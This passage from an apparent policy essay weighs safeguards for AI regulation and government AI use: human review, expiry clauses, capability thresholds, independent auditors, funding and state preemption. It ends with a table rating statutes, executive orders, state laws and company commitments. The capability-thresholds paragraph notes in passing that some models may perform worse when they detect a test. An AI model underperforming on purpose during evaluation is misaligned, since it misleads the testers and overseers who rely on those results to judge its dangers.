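Ordinary administration needs limits as well. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes that an identifiable person review any life-altering decision an AI system makes for the government, and record the reasons for approving or rejecting it. Agencies would publish lists of the systems they use for decisions, along with each system's criteria, known limitations and ways to appeal. These measures would help people challenge a decision, but the review could become a formality. An official who had to review 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each.

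Even excellent records may not be enough. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) models mathematically what happens when an honest government builds AI into its administration and a less honest one inherits it. Agencies can use AI only if they can defend its decisions, so they turn its uncertain outputs into fixed rules about what passes review. Those rules expose obvious abuses, but they also let a later president's staff submit a borderline action, see why it fails, and revise it until it passes.

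A simplified version of the model shows how the risk grows. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of passing review while doing serious damage to checks on the president. Courts fail to reverse half of those actions in time, so each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success:

| Safeguards | Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 63% |
| Limits on how often officials can use the system | 20 | 10% |
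| The same limits, plus courts that reverse 90% of harmful actions in time | 20 | 2% |

Peterson recommends both safeguards, and also recommends separating the people who evaluate an action from the people who carry it out. That would make it harder to turn feedback from the review into a successful plan.

The model isn't based on data, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such abuse is. Its most useful lesson is that records open to outside overseers reduce risk, while rigid criteria that insiders can study may increase it. Peterson also shows that a later government may repair only part of a risky system, because rebuilding it costs more than leaving it alone. Congress should therefore require the safeguards before agencies depend on these systems.

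### Designing a law that Congress rarely revisits

Peterson's model is about governments' own use of AI, but a similar problem affects rules for companies. If a testing law sets a fixed pass mark, developers can train their models to reach it without making them much safer. Several design features could help a law stay useful even if Congress doesn't amend it for years, although each can fail.

An expiry date means Congress must vote again to keep a power in place. Suppose a law lets the commerce secretary suspend dangerous models, and a president uses this power against his critics. Opponents would need 67 senators and 290 House members to repeal a permanent law over his veto, but if the power expired after four years, 41 senators could end it by blocking its renewal.

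If a duty on companies had an expiry date, 41 senators friendly to the industry could also end it by blocking its renewal. It therefore makes sense to put an expiry date on the government's emergency powers but make developers' duties permanent. Renewal can also become routine, as when Congress extended the Patriot Act's phone records provision several times before reforming it.

**Capability thresholds** apply duties to models according to what they can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. This helps keep a law from covering the wrong models as training gets cheaper. But nobody knows what a model can do before testing it, and some models may perform worse when they detect a test. A law could use computing power or spending to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply. The testers would need to vary their questions, and an outside body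 should be able to inspect the tests, since officials could use secret ones to fail a company they disliked.

**Independent auditors** make up for the government's lack of staff and are harder for a president to control, but they usually depend on the companies they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) ran an experiment to reduce this dependence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

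This is strong evidence that the way auditors are paid matters, though measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI model. Randomly assigning auditors would also be difficult at first because so few people are qualified to audit AI. Congress could still stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

**Private rights to sue** let citizens or businesses enforce a law when officials won't, which protects against capture and favoritism. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people can sue a company for damages in federal court only if its violation of the law caused them concrete harm. An employee punished for reporting a danger could sue, but someone who only feared an accident probably couldn't. Broad rights to sue can also produce weak cases that companies settle to save money.

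**Protected funding** is meant to stop a hostile president or Congress from cutting off a regulator's money. A fee on large developers, like the one New York will charge, could pay for testing without an annual appropriation. But protection alone isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was protected, and its acting head declined to ask for it. An AI law should therefore transfer the money automatically and require the agency to spend it on testing, though Congress would then lose one of its best ways to discipline a regulator that did its job badly.

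**Letting states exceed federal minimum standards** limits the damage from a weak federal law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed that a federal law override state rules on the specific safety matters that law covered. By November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. This would protect the public better if Congress wrote a poor law, but it would offer other companies little in return for their support, as would Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act.

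The stalled FRONTIER Act shows why these features need to work together. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill as introduced would give enforcement to one Commerce Department official and permanently override state rules on the same subjects. If that official chose not to act, nobody else could enforce the law. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties would fix this without requiring fifty different sets of rules.

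### Four tools under three kinds of government

Nobody knows how the government will behave over the life of an AI law, so the scores below rate how each tool would perform under three kinds of bad government. A slow government rarely passes or updates laws. A captured one lets the industry shape federal rules. An abusive one uses its powers to reward friends and punish critics. The scores are rough judgments. A 2 means the tool would probably restrain dangerous AI development without much risk of abuse, a 1 means it would help somewhat, and a 0 means it would do little good or make things worse.

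| Tool | Slow | Captured | Abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Executive order | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| State law | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Company commitment | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A statute may come late and then become outdated, but it stays in force while Congress is deadlocked. The AI industry can weaken it or use it to preempt stronger state laws. If a president abuses his power, a statute gives judges something to enforce, although he may still apply it selectively.

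Executive orders can be issued quickly, so they work well when Congress is merely slow. They work worst in the other two conditions, because one office decides both the rules and who has to follow them.

State laws score highest. Several states can act while Congress can't, and their attorneys general don't answer to the president. State laws score below 2 in the last two columns because companies lobby states too and because states can't control chip exports or the military. Their scores would fall to 0 if Congress overrode them.

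Company commitments take effect immediately, but companies can drop them just as fast. A company that has captured its regulator has little reason to make a costly promise. Under an abusive government, a company can refuse to help, as Anthropic did, but officials may punish it and buy from a competitor.

Someone who thinks slowness is the only real danger could reasonably prefer executive orders. For someone unsure which condition will hold, the lowest score in each row matters more, and only state law avoids a 0. A federal statute could match state law if it left stricter state laws in force, allowed private lawsuits and had more than one enforcer, because those protections would survive the capture of a federal agency. But Congress would have to include them before the industry was strong enough to block them.

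A few choices work under all three conditions. Public test results and incident reports are useful to voters, courts and state officials even if federal regulators ignore them. Having several enforcers limits the damage if one is understaffed, friendly to the industry or vindictive. Keeping state powers intact lets states act if Congress fails to. Secret agreements between the White House and individual companies are a poor choice because they work only if the officials who make them are both competent and honest.

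Limits on the federal government's own use of AI are harder to secure, because states can't impose them on the Pentagon and a company can impose them only on its own products. Congress would have to pass them as a statute, either with enough votes to override a veto or as part of a bill the president wants, such as the defense authorization.
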